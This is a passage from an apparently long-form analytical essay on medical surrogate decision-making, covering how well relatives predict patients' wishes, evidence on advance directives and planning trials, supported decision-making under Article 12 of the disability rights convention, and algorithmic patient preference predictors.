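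Some Japanese patients may expect their family to decide, in which case a son who consults his own preferences is doing what his father wanted. But surrogates in the Japanese survey reported that only 15.5% of patients had actually left the decision to their family. Far more had said nothing, which could mean that they trusted their family, disliked the subject or were never asked. Culture is a reason for doctors to ask patients how they want decisions made, but it doesn't establish what a particular patient wants.

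### Are relatives failing, or doing a different job?

Shapiro thinks researchers have been testing the wrong thing. In *When Life Imitates Art* (2014), she compares the accuracy experiments to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guessed each other's answers. The experiments assume, among other things, that a patient's preferences are knowable, that nothing changes over time, that surrogates have no interests of their own, and that patients want substituted judgment in the first place. If many patients want a trusted person to use her own judgment, a low accuracy score doesn't show that she has let them down.

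Relatives wrongly predict patients' wishes about 32 times in 100. If leeway is unrelated to which predictions are wrong, about 12 of those errors concern patients who would give no leeway, about 10 concern patients who would give complete leeway, and the other 10 fall in between. On this rough count, between 12 and 22 decisions in 100 would go against what the patient had authorized, instead of 32.

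That is probably too generous to relatives. Leeway covers a surrogate who knows what the patient said and decides, for her good, to do something else. It doesn't obviously cover a son who misremembers what his mother said or assumes that she shares his views. The argument also doesn't apply to patients who would give no leeway, because they asked for an accurate prediction. Relatives who override a known refusal because they want the patient to live are failing by almost any standard a patient would accept.

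So both explanations are probably right about some families, but the existing studies can't show how many, because they measure accuracy, surrogates' reasons and patients' leeway in different people. A better experiment would measure all three in the same pairs of patients and relatives. Patients would state their treatment choices, how much leeway they gave their relatives, and for what purposes. Without seeing these answers, the relatives would predict the patient's choice, make a decision and explain it. The patients would then read the decision and the reasons and say whether they accepted them.

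If relatives are using leeway that patients meant to give them, we would expect them to depart from stated wishes more often for patients who grant leeway, and we would expect those patients to mostly accept the result. If relatives depart just as often for patients who grant none, they are failing at the task or don't know what it is. How patients react to the relatives' reasons would matter too. A mother might forgive her daughter for choosing an operation to relieve the mother's pain but be angry if the daughter chose it out of guilt.

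Such an experiment would still ask patients who have capacity about imaginary illnesses, and people may be more forgiving of a decision that nobody will carry out. But a doctor can ask part of the question while the patient can still answer. The bookkeeper told her son what she feared but never said how far he could use his own judgment. He may assume that she wanted strict obedience and refuse a tube she would have trusted him to try for a few months, or assume that she trusted him completely and keep her alive in the way she asked him not to.

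## Do advance directives make patients' wishes known and followed?

If the bookkeeper had filled in an advance directive after visiting her neighbor, her son could have shown it to the doctors instead of repeating a remark from a car ride twelve years earlier. Americans have heard for decades that they should complete these documents, but researchers have often failed to find that they affect patients' care.

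### Instructions, appointments and orders

Shapiro (2023) distinguishes instructional directives, or living wills, from proxy directives, which name a surrogate. Both take effect only when the patient loses capacity.

A medical order applies as soon as a doctor or another authorized clinician signs it. The most familiar is the do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which means staff should not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stops. POLST ("physician orders for life-sustaining treatment") is an American form for people who are seriously ill or frail. It covers several decisions, such as whether to take the patient to a hospital. A paramedic can act on a POLST form immediately, but with a living will she first has to judge whether it applies yet.

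Medical orders help only if someone writes them and they match the patient's wishes. Detering, Hancock and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care*, interviewed 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over in Melbourne. 117 patients said they would not want CPR, but only 58 of the 309 had a DNR form from their admission, so at least 59 of the 117 had no such form. Sviri and colleagues cite a multicenter study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

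### What has to go right

A living will works only if a person completes it, has settled wishes about the situations it covers, and states them in a way that fits the illness she later gets. Then someone has to find the document, and the people treating her have to understand and follow it.

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argue in *Enough* that living wills cannot meet these demands and that the policy of promoting them should end. They accept, for the sake of argument, that it would be good for patients to control their care this way, and deny only that living wills can achieve it. They do not object to naming a surrogate, and they would consider recommending a living will to some patients, such as those whose medical situation is clear and whose crisis is imminent.

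### Completing the document

In a newspaper article, Fagerlin and Schneider complained that too few people have living wills. A new law may not quickly change this. Three years after South Korea passed a law on life-sustaining treatment decisions, only 3.5% of adults had an advance directive, according to *Comparison of the end-of-life decisions of patients with hospital-acquired pneumonia*. The rate was higher among American intensive care patients in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, 40% of whom had completed a directive before they entered the hospital.

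Many more patients complete advance directives when someone helps them. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care for Adults*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of a 672-patient trial of nurse-led palliative care. Among patients who received this care, 43.2% completed a directive, compared with 18.1% of the others. In a Swiss hospital trial, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, 92% of the patients who received planning had a directive at discharge, compared with 33% of the control group.

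But help with planning can come after a patient has lost capacity. Detering's team excluded 368 of the 871 patients they screened (42%) for this reason. *Prevalence and predictors of advance directive among terminally ill patients in Taiwan* found that directives were signed an average of 8.45 days before death. Caregivers, mostly the patient's children, signed 95% of them, and 35% of the patients were in a coma at the time. Staff complied with 99% of the directives, but most of them recorded a family's decision rather than the patient's wishes.

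### Having a wish and putting it into words

People may complete a form before they have a settled view. Schneider, in *New report living wills doomed to failure*, points to research in which people had trouble predicting which snacks or groceries they would want the following week. He doubts that they can better predict what they would want in an illness they have never had. Earlier studies disagreed about how stable treatment preferences are, but changes are common in some groups. In one study cited in Sviri's review, more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease changed their minds about CPR or ventilation at least once in a year.

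A conversation can change a preference too. Before the Melbourne researchers divided their patients into groups, 74% of those later offered planning said they would want life-prolonging treatment. Of the 108 who expressed wishes or appointed a surrogate during planning, only three wanted such treatment unconditionally. Another 39 wanted it if the doctor expected a good outcome, 39 refused it, and the rest were undecided or left the decision to someone else. The two sets of answers are not strictly comparable, because the first question did not offer "it depends on the outcome" as a reply. Patients who answer yes on a form may want treatment only in some circumstances, but not say so until someone asks.

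Even a patient who knows what she wants must write instructions for an illness she cannot foresee. Clayton and colleagues note that directives and DNR forms don't cover many of the situations that arise in dementia. *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) describes directives as often too vague or too prescriptive to guide care.

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) tested whether surrogates can learn what a patient wants from a completed directive. Ditto's team recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses. In one of five groups, surrogates made their predictions without a directive. In the other four groups, they first read a directive that the patient had completed, based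 either on specific scenarios or on general values, and in two of these groups they also discussed it with the patient.

None of the four methods significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. This is the best evidence that writing wishes down does not convey them, because the study randomly assigned which surrogates saw a directive. Those surrogates made their predictions right after reading it, so lost forms and forgotten conversations cannot explain the result. Where the patient had no earlier directive, discussion did make some pairs more comfortable and more confident that the surrogate understood. But their accuracy did not improve, and the added confidence could make a surrogate less likely to ask the questions that would expose a mistake.

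### Getting the wishes to the doctors

SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, was the largest attempt to bring patients' wishes to their doctors' attention. It began by observing 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995, *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*). Only 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid CPR. Doctors wrote 46% of DNR orders in the last two days of the patient's life.

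The researchers then ran a trial with another 4,804 patients, randomizing their doctors by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of survival and disability. A trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to learn the patient's preferences and encourage planning. None of the five targeted outcomes improved. Doctors did not write DNR orders any earlier, and patients who died had spent about as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma as those in the control group. Doctors' knowledge of which patients refused CPR may have risen by about a fifth, but the result was also compatible with no change.

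In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their CPR preferences with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. The program depended on these conversations but barely increased them, so its failure is weak evidence of what doctors do when they know a patient's wishes. Patients' written directives often hadn't reached their doctors either. *Advance directives have little impact on EOL care*, a trade report on SUPPORT, says that only one in ten patients with a directive had discussed it with their physicians when writing it, and that about a third had their wishes in the medical record.

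Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted other people's explanations for the intervention's failure into eleven groups. They examined ten and judged each inadequate, including that the nurses were too polite, that doctors ignored the nurses too easily, and that the nurses met the patients too late. The eleventh was that improving individual decisions is the wrong way to improve the care of dying patients, and they urged further thought about the assumptions behind the design. Several of them had run SUPPORT, so they knew it well but were also judging criticisms of their own work.

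### Following the wishes

*Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death*, the study of 3,746 older Americans who had died, reports far more favorable results. Silveira and colleagues used proxies' reports to compare the preferences in people's living wills with the care they received. Among people who had lost capacity, 83.2% of those who had asked for limited care received it, and 97.1% of those who had asked for comfort care received that. Only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five of them got it. People who had appointed a surrogate were less likely to die in a hospital.

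Proxies answered these questions after the patient's death, and a daughter who had agreed to comfort care might well remember that her mother wanted it. People who sign living wills may also have families and doctors who would have limited treatment anyway. In Sviri's review, by contrast, directives had little effect on the use of life support among patients aged 80 or over in 24 Canadian intensive care units. Both findings could be right, because a patient whose directive kept her out of intensive care would be counted in a study of deaths but not in a study of intensive care patients.

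The Melbourne trial is the strongest evidence that planning can make patients' wishes known and followed. Trained nurses and other health workers talked with patients for a median of one hour over one to three meetings, and relatives attended 72% of the discussions. The staff encouraged patients to name a surrogate, put the plans where doctors would find them and told doctors about any wishes. Within six months, 56 of the 309 patients had died. Doctors had known and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who died in the planning group (86%), compared with 8 of the 27 in the control group (30%).

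Most of the difference came from doctors knowing the wishes at all:

| Patients who died | Planning group (29) | Control group (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors knew and followed their wishes | 25 | 8 |
| Doctors knew their wishes but did not follow them | 1 | 2 |
| Doctors did not know their wishes | 3 | 17 |

Even in the control group, doctors followed the wishes of 8 of the 10 patients whose wishes they knew. This suggests that hospitals mainly need to find out what patients want, and that doctors rarely knowingly disregard those wishes, though ten patients are too few to estimate how often this happens.

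The trial's measure of success also favors planning. It counted every patient with unknown wishes as a failure, although some of them must have received the care they wanted, by luck or because most people would have wanted it. If 60% of the patients with unknown wishes did, the control group's score would rise from 30% to about 67% and the planning group's from 86% to about 92%, which would shrink the gap from 57 points to 25. That would still be a large benefit, but the trial needs to be repeated, because it took place in a single hospital and the two researchers who decided whether doctors had complied also led the planning program.

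Detering and colleagues explain why SUPPORT failed by comparing it with their own program. They say it lacked four of the five elements they identify in successful planning: trained facilitators, patient-centered discussions, family involvement, correct filing, and education of doctors.

### The case against advance care planning

Fagerlin and Schneider criticized the living will. Morrison, Meier and Arnold, all palliative care specialists, go further and conclude that advance care planning as a whole has failed to improve care at the end of life. Meier told KFF Health News that the effort "doesn't achieve the results that we hoped it would".

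Their 2021 article cites a review of 80 reviews, which found no evidence that planning influenced decisions or made care more likely to match patients' goals. It also cites five later randomized trials, with 282 to 12,479 participants, in cancer centers, nursing homes, primary care and outpatient clinics. None found meaningful differences in patients' quality of life, use of health care or how well care matched their goals.

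Those results should be taken seriously, but they prove less than the article claims. One of the five, a trial of 515 patients by Halpern and colleagues, compared directives with different default options, so it could show whether the wording of a form matters, but not whether having a directive is better than having none. Use of health care is also a poor measure of whether patients' wishes were followed. If planning led half of a group to receive more treatment and the other half less, as each patient had asked, average use might not change.

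A trial could also miss a real benefit because each step loses some patients. Suppose a program raises the share of patients with a directive by 25 percentage points, as the nurses' program did, and each of the four later steps succeeds 80% of the time. Then about 10 patients in 100 have an additional directive that works (25 × 0.8⁴). If a third of them would otherwise have received different care, the program changes care for about 3 in 100. A trial would need several thousand patients who needed such decisions to detect so small a difference. The 80% and the one-third are invented, and the example supports the idea of directives more than it supports spending money on them, because so few patients would receive different care.

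Morrison and colleagues think planning has harms besides its financial cost. Patients leave planning sessions with serious misconceptions about life-sustaining treatment, and doctors and relatives often misinterpret the documents. A directive can also replace a conversation that should have happened. Morrison and colleagues say this occurred in overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff followed documents instead of talking to patients or their surrogates.

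### Which outcomes have moved?

Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling published a response to the 2021 article, and the dispute continued on GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, where the guests agreed on more than the hosts had expected. Defenders of planning often argue that it helps people in ways that treatment records do not capture. In Melbourne, 8 of the 27 bereaved relatives in the control group had clinically significant symptoms of depression, compared with none of the 29 in the planning group. The Swiss patients who received planning also felt much less conflicted about their decisions, scoring about 13 on a scale of decisional conflict, compared with 36 in the control group. The two Swiss groups did not differ in anxiety or depression, though, and at discharge the researchers lacked data on 20 patients in the planning group and only 4 in the control group.

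These benefits are worth having even if treatment stays the same. But they cannot replace the original aim of making patients' wishes known and followed, since the pairs in Ditto's study also felt better even though the surrogates did not predict patients' wishes more accurately.

Recent studies mostly report gains in the early steps of planning and in how people feel. In the nurses' trial, 45.1% of patients in the intervention group discussed the end of life, compared with 14.8% in the comparison group. In *Advance care planning by proxy for residential aged care facility residents*, a 2026 pilot, 21 surrogates received help planning for people who had already lost capacity. The surrogates felt less conflicted afterwards, but the study had no control group. Whiteford, Curley and colleagues (2025) interviewed Australian families for *Family and carer experiences of advanced care planning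 processes and outcomes*. The families described the process as overwhelming but said that completing a plan had brought them together.

Evidence that people come to agree on the goals of care is less consistent. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a 2025 review, concludes that video aids improve agreement between residents, families and staff in the short term but not reliably later on. Yet in one trial it describes, by Hanson and colleagues, the groups did not differ until after three months, with a difference found by nine months or death. Even when a family and a doctor agree on a goal, it can be one that the patient would have rejected.

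Large trials often cannot check whether patients received the care they wanted. *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of an Advance Care Planning Program* (Hickman, Stump and colleagues, 2025) studied 132 nursing homes using insurance claims and routine assessments. Such data can show that a resident went to the hospital, but not whether she would have wanted to go.

### Preparing a surrogate instead

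Planning has changed since SUPPORT, and both sides now put less weight on forms. Detering's team wrote that documents alone were unlikely to improve outcomes, and found it more useful to have patients focus on goals than on specific treatments. Morrison and colleagues would have people appoint a trusted surrogate in advance, then focus on that surrogate's discussions with doctors when a real decision arises. In I.M. Matters' *Rethinking advance care planning* (2022), Meier suggests concentrating on patients who are already seriously ill. The Catholic Health Association's *Plea to rethink advance care planning draws praise and criticism* reports a proposal to reward communication skills and lasting relationships between patients and clinicians.

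Unlike a document, a surrogate can learn the diagnosis, question the doctors, see how the patient responds to a few weeks of treatment and change her mind. When a patient has named a surrogate, the hospital also knows whom to ask, which might have prevented part of the dispute between the Schiavo and Schindler families.

There is still little evidence that this produces decisions closer to the patient's wishes. Surrogates whom patients choose predict those wishes no better than next of kin, and the discussions Ditto tested did not improve surrogates' predictions. Several of the weaknesses that Morrison and colleagues find in planning would remain, because a surrogate still has to separate her own feelings from the patient's and stand up to a doctor who recommends something else. Morrison and colleagues call for research into preparing families for real decisions. Their alternative is promising,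 but it has not yet met the standard they set for planning.

### Instructions written before the facts

If the bookkeeper had written a directive after visiting her neighbor that refused life support in the event of terminal illness or permanent unconsciousness, it would not have covered a stroke that left her awake and perhaps able to improve. If she had refused all feeding tubes, the directive would have covered her case exactly, but it might have ruled out a few months of feeding that she would have accepted had she known there was a chance of recovery. More specific wording leaves less for her son to interpret, but increases the risk that the directive gives a clear instruction for a situation she did not have in mind.

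She could have avoided some of this by writing down her reasons, what she would accept for a limited time, and how much leeway her son had. Even that might not have helped much, since Ditto found that directives based on values helped surrogates no more than those based on scenarios.

Instructions are more likely to work when the patient writes them late, knowing most of the facts. Mr. H knew which disease he had, how it would affect his breathing and what a ventilator would do, and he repeated his refusal when he needed one. His case is close to the exception that Fagerlin and Schneider allow. Patients with other progressive illnesses can revise their directives after the diagnosis and again as the disease advances, and their doctors can then write orders that reflect their current wishes. The bookkeeper had no warning before her stroke, so her son would have had to interpret whatever she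 had written.

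## Can support replace deciding for someone?

Suppose that six weeks after her stroke the bookkeeper still cannot swallow safely and says only a few words, but she can now follow short sentences, nod and point at pictures. Her doctors could assess her capacity and, if she lacks it, ask her son to decide about the longer-term feeding tube. In supported decision-making, they would first try to help her decide for herself.

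### What Article 12 requires

Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to act on them in ways the law recognizes, such as signing a contract or consenting to an operation. Article 12 of the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a 2006 United Nations treaty, gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. States must also give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity.

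The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interpreted this article in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The Committee distinguishes legal capacity, which everyone has, from mental capacity, the decision-making skills that vary between people and with circumstances. It holds that states may not deny anyone legal capacity because those skills are impaired. It therefore rejects laws that deny legal capacity because of a diagnosis or because the person's choice looks bad, and it also rejects the usual test of decision-making capacity.

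In the Committee's view, states must abolish guardianship, not just offer support alongside it, and must not let substitute decision-makers consent to treatment for people with disabilities. When nobody can establish what an adult wants even after significant efforts, others must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of her best interests.

The Committee objects that people apply the usual test in a discriminatory way, and that the test rests on the assumption that we can measure the inner workings of someone's mind, yet people who fail it lose a basic right. Assessments can go badly wrong, as when a psychiatrist misjudged Earle Spring because he did not recognize Spring's aphasia. But doctors also make mistakes if they treat a confused nod as consent, and abolishing the test would not prevent those mistakes.

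It is also debatable whether the treaty demands this much. Article 12 never mentions substitute decision-making. It requires that measures relating to legal capacity be proportional, last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular independent review. Those limits make more sense for guardianship than for help a person has asked for. When Canada and Australia ratified the treaty, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions. The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it. The Committee has kept to its position, although it replaced the paragraph defining substitute decision-making in 2018. In 2025 it cited the general comment when it raised concerns about guardianship in North Korea (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

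### Helping the bookkeeper decide

Support for the decision about the tube might go like this:

1. Staff treat anything that clouds her thinking, such as an infection, find her glasses and hearing aid, and choose the time of day when she is most alert. The tube in her nose is still feeding her, so nobody needs an answer today.

2. A speech therapist finds out how reliably she can say yes and no. He starts with questions whose answers he knows, then asks each important question in two opposite forms: does she want the new tube, and does she want to go without it? If she nods at everything, her answers will contradict each other. If she answers at random, four such pairs will all favor the same choice only once in 128 times (2 × (1/4)⁴).

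3. A doctor explains the options one at a time, using short sentences and photographs. She could have the tube, try careful feeding by mouth with a risk of choking and pneumonia, or have comfort care without a tube. The doctor also explains what will happen if she puts off the decision.

4. Consistent answers don't prove that she has understood, so the doctor asks her to pick the picture of what would follow from each choice. He repeats this the next day.

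5. Her son reminds her of what she said about machines and asks whether she meant a tube like this one. He had needed five uncertain inferences to get from that remark to a refusal, and she can now correct some of them with a nod.

6. The therapist asks her again without her son in the room.

7. Suppose she accepts the tube and points to a date on a calendar three months away. Staff record her choice, how she expressed it and when they will ask again.

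Someone can accept all of this and still reject the Committee's more radical claims. An assessor using the usual test might well find that, with this much help, she has capacity for the decision. The two approaches differ only if her answers still contradict each other or she still can't connect the pictures to her own situation.

### Ireland, British Columbia and Texas

Irish law requires this kind of help but keeps the test the Committee rejects. Under the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, a person can pass this test even if she needed plain language or pictures, or soon forgot the explanation, provided she remembered it long enough to choose. The Act's guiding principles add that an unwise choice does not by itself show incapacity. Nobody may consider her unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.

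The Act provides three levels of help:

- A **decision-making assistant**, whom she appoints, gathers and explains information, finds out what she wants and helps her express it. He may not decide for her, and the law treats the decision as hers.
- A **co-decision-maker**, a relative or friend she trusts, decides jointly with her. The agreement takes effect only after registration, for which a health professional must state that she can make the decisions with his help.
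- A **decision-making representative**, whom a court appoints, decides for her. A court can do this if she would lack capacity even with a co-decision-maker, or if she needs one and no suitable person is available.

A co-decision-maker must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm to that person or someone else is reasonably foreseeable. This rule resembles the harm threshold that protects parents' choices from the state in pediatrics, except that it protects the person's choice from her helper. If the bookkeeper's son were her co-decision-maker, he would have to accept her decision to have the tube even if he thought it was a mistake.

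British Columbia's Representation Agreement Act helps people with more serious impairments. An adult can name a representative for a standard set of matters even if she could not make a contract or manage her own health care. The relevant factors include whether she communicates a wish for help, shows preferences, and trusts the person she is naming. But the representative may make decisions for her as well as help her make them. In 2015, Texas became the first American state to pass a law on supported decision-making agreements. Its agreements never let the supporter decide, but they are meant for adults with disabilities who do not count as incapacitated under guardianship law, which leaves out many of the people who most need help. All three places still allow courts to appoint someone to decide for an adult, so none does what the Committee asks.

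Ireland is still dismantling its older system, wardship, in which a court took control of an adult's affairs. After the Act came fully into force in April 2023, the courts had until April 26, 2026, to review the capacity of every adult ward. The Department of Children, Disability and Equality acknowledged that some wards had not had their reviews, and the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) reported that a significant number of cases would miss the deadline. An amending act of March 31, 2026, lets the wardship court extend the time in individual cases. Inclusion Europe, an advocacy organization, reports that many other European countries still allow the partial or full removal of legal capacity.

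### When support is not enough

A patient in a coma cannot take part in a decision, even with support. The Committee recommends that decisions about a person's bodily integrity be made only with their free and informed consent, which an unconscious patient could have given only in advance. It counts advance planning as a form of support, and it would let people choose when their directives take effect instead of tying this to a finding of incapacity. That would suit Mr. H, who knew what was coming. But most patients have left no instructions that fit their situation, so someone must interpret what they would want. The Committee does not specify who.

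In severe dementia, there may be plenty of evidence of what the patient wants, but it may conflict. Margo's imagined directive expresses her will, and her pleasure in painting suggests what she would prefer now. The Committee does not explain which should prevail. "Will" could mean the lasting convictions that Dworkin wanted to protect, and "preferences" what she wants today, but then his dispute with Dresser would continue in new terms. Irish law doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires anyone who intervenes to give effect to both past and present wishes, as far as is practicable.

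Choices that could kill the patient are harder still. The Committee says that protecting people from others' influence should leave them the right to take risks and make mistakes, which is a good reason to respect an informed refusal. But the Tennessee woman with gangrene wanted both to live and to keep her feet. Doctors could have offered her more time, a second surgeon's opinion, or a chance to talk it through with a friend. If she still insisted on both, they would have to operate against her wish to keep her feet, or not operate and probably let her die against her wish to live. Neither the right to make mistakes nor respect for her will settles which wish to follow. The usual test at least identifies her inability to weigh one wish against the other as the problem.

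### Is this substituted judgment under another name?

For an unconscious patient, the best interpretation of will and preferences is very close to substituted judgment. Brother Fox's community would consult the same remarks and religious commitments under either standard. They could also make the same errors, because changing the legal name of the task does not make relatives' predictions more accurate.

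Substituted judgment and best interpretation differ more for patients who are awake. Substituted judgment made little sense for John Storar, who had never had capacity. Someone using best interpretation could consider how he reacted to transfusions and what he enjoyed, without imagining what he would want if he understood cancer. This standard also counts a patient's present wishes even if the patient lacks capacity, as England's Mental Capacity Act does.

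However, to get from Storar's reactions to a decision about his treatment, someone would have to judge how much discomfort a few more months of life were worth to him. Hale's version of best interests, which starts from the patient's point of view, already requires that judgment. The Committee reasonably wants to stop decision-makers from imposing their own idea of a good life. But if the evidence of what someone wants runs out, an interpreter still has to decide, and he may well rely on his own idea of what is good for her while calling it her will.

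### Influence from the supporter

A surrogate's decision is openly his own, so others can question it. In supported decision-making, the law treats the decision as the patient's, and a supporter's influence is harder to see. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities identifies undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between supporter and patient. This covers a son who threatens to stop visiting his mother, but it may not cover a son who sounds worried as he explains a treatment to a mother who hates to upset him.

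Supporters can even take over without knowing it. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. When researchers in the early 1990s showed the helper and the typist different pictures, the typed words matched what the helper had seen. Many helpers had sincerely believed the words came from the other person. The Committee insists that support be available even to people whose way of communicating very few others understand. Those people need support most, but their supporters' accounts are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Staff can adapt the researchers' method by telling the bookkeeper something while her son is out of the room, then seeing whether the answers he reports from her reflect it.

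Irish law mostly tries to prevent deliberate abuse. Anyone who uses fraud, coercion or undue influence to make someone sign a support agreement faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €50,000. Making a place in a care home depend on signing counts as coercion or undue influence. The owner of a care home cannot become a resident's assistant or co-decision-maker unless they are close relatives. Anyone can complain about an assistant to the official who oversees these arrangements. These rules are sensible, but few people will complain if the supporter means well and the patient doesn't notice that he is steering her.

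### Does support lead to better decisions?

There is little evidence on whether support can replace deciding for someone. In 2013 the law professor Nina Kohn and two colleagues warned that little was known about how supported decision-making worked in practice or what its results were. They thought it might also let supporters exert undue influence. Some evidence supports individual techniques, such as the dementia video in Volandes's small trial, but that trial did not test whether a supporter helped someone with impaired capacity make their own choice.

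A patient may be happy with a decision that her supporter in effect made, so patients' satisfaction can't settle this. Researchers could instead randomly assign patients to trained supporters who hold opposite views about a treatment. If the supporters only help patients understand and express themselves, about the same share of patients should accept the treatment in both groups. A large difference would show that the supporters' views were affecting patients' decisions. The experiment would also need to measure whether patients understood more than they did without help. We would still learn little about support from sons and daughters, who know the patient better than a trained stranger but have more at stake.

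### Digital tools for making a choice

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes as into algorithms that predict them. They would reserve prediction for when the patient left no guidance. Their first reason is that a wish someone has formed and expressed is direct evidence, whereas a prediction is only an inference. Their second comes from Buchanan and Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". On this view, a patient exercises self-determination by signing a directive, but not by having their wishes predicted correctly.

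The first reason is weaker than it looks, because many seriously ill people change their answers and the surrogates in Ditto's study predicted no better after reading a directive. The second depends on the person having thought about the choice, not on accuracy, so it provides little reason to follow a form that someone clicked through in five minutes.

Most of the tools that Funer and Hempeler describe are for planning ahead. The website PREPARE for Your Care helps users explore their values, talk to relatives and doctors, and write down their preferences. The DiAD app simulates future health states so that users can record what they would want in them. These tools could have helped the bookkeeper only before her stroke. Now she would benefit more from visual aids, a program that breaks a decision into small questions, or a language model that rewrites a doctor's explanation in simpler words.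 Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which web-based planning programs improved users' knowledge and communication and led more people to document their wishes. Another review found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope".

They also warn that such software may nudge people toward particular choices, oversimplify difficult trade-offs or invent medical facts. A program that simplifies an explanation must leave things out, and the omissions can change the person's answer. If the bookkeeper's screen showed a meal for the tube and a grave for the alternative, she might understand both pictures and still not choose freely.

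Predictions could also help people make their own choices. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposed algorithm that would tell a user what share of similar people would choose resuscitation if their chance of leaving the hospital alive were above 30%. The user could then accept or reject that choice for herself. Seeing what most people want might make her go along with them, so the algorithm should ask for her own view first.

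## Can statistics about other people predict a patient's choice?

A patient preference predictor (PPP) is an algorithm that predicts a patient's treatment choice from data on what similar people want. It could show a competent patient what similar people choose, and it could also help after she has lost capacity and can no longer accept or reject the suggestion. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the proposal in 2014, hoping that a PPP would make substituted judgment more accurate and relieve surrogates of some of the strain of guessing.

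Building and using a PPP would take four steps:

1. Researchers survey thousands of people who have capacity. Each person says whether they would accept a particular treatment in a particular condition, and reports traits such as age, sex, religion and past illnesses.
2. The researchers fit a statistical model that relates the traits to the answers.
3. When a patient loses capacity, her doctor enters her traits, her condition and the treatment in question.
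4. The model returns the probability that she would want the treatment.

Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, who might go to intensive care. The PPP would estimate her choice from the answers of thousands of people with similar demographics.

Suppose a model predicts whether the bookkeeper would refuse a long-term feeding tube after a severe stroke. It gives everyone a starting score of −0.4, then adds 0.5 for people over 75, 0.3 for women and 0.2 for widows and widowers. Her score is 0.6, which the usual formula converts to a probability of refusal of 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.6), or about 65%. These numbers are invented, but a simple PPP could work this way.

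A probability is more useful to her son than a plain yes or no. On the earlier assumptions about how bad each mistake would be, he should be 90% sure she would refuse the tube before he refuses it ten days after the stroke, but only 60% sure if she is no better after six months. If the prediction were 65%, he should continue feeding her for now, but the same prediction would favor stopping if she were no better in six months.

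### From a single rule to a trained model

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a much cruder version in 2007, applying one rule to everyone: a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. The rule correctly predicted patients' stated choices about 78% of the time, as did their surrogates. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* suggests that a fuller model might be more accurate than surrogates, because the rule ignored traits such as age. That is possible, but a single rule does well only when most people agree, which leaves less for personal traits to explain.

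In 2025 Georg Starke and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof of concept for a PPP trained by machine learning. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people, according to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Their models predicted whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. To test the models on answers that hadn't been used to train them, the researchers divided the respondents into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

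Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, describes the three models the researchers compared. The first model used demographic facts such as age, sex and number of children. The second added clinical information, such as diagnoses and smoking. The third also used answers about the person's values and outlook, including how much they minded being a burden or dying alone, and how often they prayed.

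The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the respondents' partners. The podcast's hosts put the partners at around 58%, the demographic model above 60% and the most personal model above 70%. Those figures are too imprecise to show whether personal data added ten points or less than one. The hosts also report that demographic facts were the strongest predictors, ahead of values and medical history, which suggests the extra data may add little.

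Partners were right about as often as someone who guessed that everybody wanted CPR would have been. In *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, an analysis of 1,430 people from the same Swiss survey, 58.6% wanted it. The best model, at 70.6%, would beat that guess by about 12 points, which is a real gain. But *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* puts the share who wanted CPR at 65.2%, after weighting the answers to represent the older Swiss population. If the model did no better than 70.6% in that population, its advantage over the guess would be at most about five points.

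The comparison may also be unfair to partners, because they could say they didn't know, whereas the algorithm always gave an answer. If 15% of partners said they didn't know and were counted as wrong in the 58% figure, the partners who did answer were right 68% of the time (58 / 85).

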